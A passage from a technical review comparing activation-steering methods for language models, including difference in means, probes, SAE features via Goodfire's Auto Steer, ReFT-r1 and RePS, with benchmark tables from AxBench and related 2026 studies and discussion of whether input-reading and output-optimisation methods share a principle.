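| Difference in means, shuffled labels | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −0.01 |

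Yang and colleagues conclude that learned interventions tend to offer better trade-offs than methods that need no optimisation. The table supports the narrower claim that training usually helps when it uses the model's outputs. The probe is also trained, but did worse than the difference in means on both models. ODESteer, which follows a trained barrier function, gained only 0.04 on the larger model, about as much as the control with shuffled labels.

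### Topics and traits

Almost all of these scores measure how well a method can insert a topic into an answer. Wehner and colleagues conclude that the choice between input reading and output optimisation depends on the concept, citing two comparisons they consider unbiased. Konen and colleagues found input reading better for steering sentiment, while output optimisation did better on concrete topics in AxBench. But AxBench isn't fully neutral, because Wu and colleagues, who created it, also invented ReFT-r1, one of the methods it tests.

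Several other papers report that a new output-optimisation method beats input reading. The survey found none reporting that a new input-reading method beats output optimisation, probably because the inventors of input-reading methods hadn't run the comparison. Wehner and colleagues give a similar warning about comparisons between steering and prompting, most of which come from papers about steering. They count 18 comparisons in which steering controlled behaviour better than prompting and 7 in which it did worse. In AxBench, which compared many methods, prompting did better than all the others.

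More recent results also suggest that the concept matters. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UniSteer*, compared CAA with LoReFT on three small models while testing a method of their own:

| Model | Topics, CAA | Topics, LoReFT | Traits, CAA | Traits, LoReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.04 | 0.42 | 67.3 | 20.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.14 | 0.56 | 28.0 | 54.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.11 | 0.60 | 80.7 | 42.8 |

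LoReFT won on topics every time, and CAA won on traits such as sycophancy in two of the three models. The topic scores cover only ten concepts. For traits, CAA used 512 examples that the researchers had filtered for strong expression of the trait, while LoReFT used the original training data. CAA's advantage may therefore come partly from better examples.

Even for one set of traits in one model, the ranking can depend on how much incoherence the researcher accepts. At a coherence of 80 out of 100, Heyman and Vandeputte's difference in means beat their trained fixed vectors in Qwen2.5 7B. When they required the coherence that prompting achieved, the difference in means scored 34.8, compared with 48.8 for the vector trained to match activations and 51.8 for the vector trained on likelihood.

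### A product that steers SAE features automatically

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested Auto Steer, a tool from Goodfire. A user describes a behaviour in words, and the tool generates examples with and without that behaviour, finds SAE features that distinguish them, and optimises the values to set those features to. It therefore combines a learned dictionary with labelled examples and optimisation.

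The researchers used 14 behaviours, such as being humorous or empathetic, and 171 questions from the MMLU exam. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was 64% without steering and 46% with Auto Steer, and coherence fell from 4.6 to 2.2 out of 5. With Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy fell from 86% to 73% and coherence from 4.9 to 3.9. Asking for the behaviour in the prompt cost neither model any accuracy or coherence. (Answers without the required answer tag counted as wrong, so some of the lost accuracy may be lost formatting.)

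But prompting also had little effect on behaviour. It raised the behaviour score from 2.78 to 2.98 in the smaller model and from 3.09 to 3.11 in the larger, while Auto Steer raised it to 3.34 and 3.57, so the comparison is between a weak intervention and a stronger one. Sprejer and colleagues tested one tool at its default strength, and acknowledge that a lower strength might have preserved more ability. Their results are a good reason not to use those defaults where accuracy matters, but they don't establish that SAE features do more damage than other vectors with the same effect on behaviour.

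### How much of the ranking is due to the family?

The clearest evidence against ranking whole families is the vector trained on likelihood, the simplest form of output optimisation. Three teams trained one for layer 20 of the same two models:

| Team | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 0.001 | 0.024 |
| Yang and colleagues (gain over no steering) | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte | 0.504 | 0.633 |

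Details of training probably explain this wide range, because the teams' scoring differs too little to account for it. Yang and colleagues used the same learning rate for this vector in both models, although they halved it for ReFT-r1 in the larger one. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) notes that gradient-based methods can steer strongly but have more settings to tune. A low score for an optimised vector may mean only that nobody found good settings for it.

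For SAEs, the choice of feature matters most. Wu and colleagues started from automatic feature descriptions, which often describe single words and miss broader ideas, and they attribute part of the SAEs' poor result to this. They also tried choosing features by how well they detect a concept, which is the wrong criterion for steering. Arad and colleagues chose features by their effect on the output, and this raised the scores considerably.

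The layer matters too. In the 9B model, difference in means beat the SAE feature by 0.322 to 0.191 at layer 20, but only by 0.158 to 0.140 at layer 31. Averaged over all settings, difference in means won 59% of its comparisons with the SAE feature, counting ties as half a win.

The single vectors in AxBench and in Yang and colleagues' suite give the fairest comparisons of input reading with output optimisation, because within each study the methods used the same examples, acted at the same layers and had their strengths tuned. In AxBench, however, GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma the negative ones, so the difference in means partly represents the difference between two writers. GPT-4o mini was also the judge, which could favour a vector that had learned its style. Yang and colleagues removed both problems by having another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, write both answers to each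 instruction. RePS and ReFT-r1 still beat the difference in means on both models tested.

Strength doesn't explain that lead either, because at any given relevance score in AxBench, ReFT-r1 expressed the concept more strongly than the other vectors did. But neither study took activations from the last token of a prompt asking for the concept, which Ye and colleagues found to be a much better source than finished answers, so input reading may be able to steer better than these scores suggest. The task also favours output optimisation, because its training rewards answers much like those the judge rewards.

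### Different principles, or better estimates of one target?

If output optimisation still steered better after all these controls, one explanation would be that both families estimate the same ideal direction and output optimisation makes better use of limited data. In that case, the gap should shrink as the number of examples grows.

Yang and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. On the 9B model, ReFT-r1 led the difference in means by 0.02 when each method had 24 examples per concept and by 0.23 when each had 144. RePS led it by 0.37 with 24 examples and by 0.53 with 144. The two tests used different prompts and sampling settings, so the exact figures aren't comparable, but there is no sign that the gap narrows with more data. More data would probably do little for the difference in means, which had nearly stopped changing by about 100 examples in Braun's tests (though the 500 examples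 used for comparison included those 100).

The gap is therefore unlikely to be mainly sampling noise, but it could still be a permanent bias. In the two-dimensional example, if the output depended only on the first number, a push along the difference in means would have 89% of the best possible effect, however many examples the researcher collected. We could call the difference in means an estimate of a different target or a biased estimate of the same one, and the steering scores would be identical either way. To choose between these descriptions, we need a theory that defines the target in advance.

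The log-density ratio in Zhao and colleagues' account is one such target for input reading. If the two classes are Gaussian with equal covariance, the ratio rises fastest along the ideal probe's direction, which *TopoSteer* (2026) describes as the optimal linear direction under a two-Gaussian model. A probe should then steer at least as well as the difference in means. In AxBench the probe steered much worse despite detecting concepts equally well, so an inaccurate classifier can't easily explain the failure. The choice of distance measure might explain it, because under a different measure the ratio can rise fastest along the difference in means. A lasting gap between the two methods is therefore compatible with a shared principle.

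No known formula turns the difference in means into a vector like the one RePS finds. If a conversion fixed in advance closed the gap between them, the two families would probably be using the same information and measuring distance differently. If closing it required training on outputs, the gap would come from information about how later layers respond. None of these evaluations tested this.

An SAE's steering score is even harder to interpret, because a low score may mean that the dictionary lacks the right feature or that someone picked the wrong one. It would be fairer to choose the best feature by steering on one set of instructions and then measure it on another. That would show how useful the dictionary is, but a good feature could still steer well because of a different objective.

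Similar scores are no better as evidence of a shared principle. In AxBench, PCA on the positive examples scored 0.105 for steering and the probe scored 0.098, although PCA finds the direction of greatest variation within one class and the probe finds a direction that separates the two classes.
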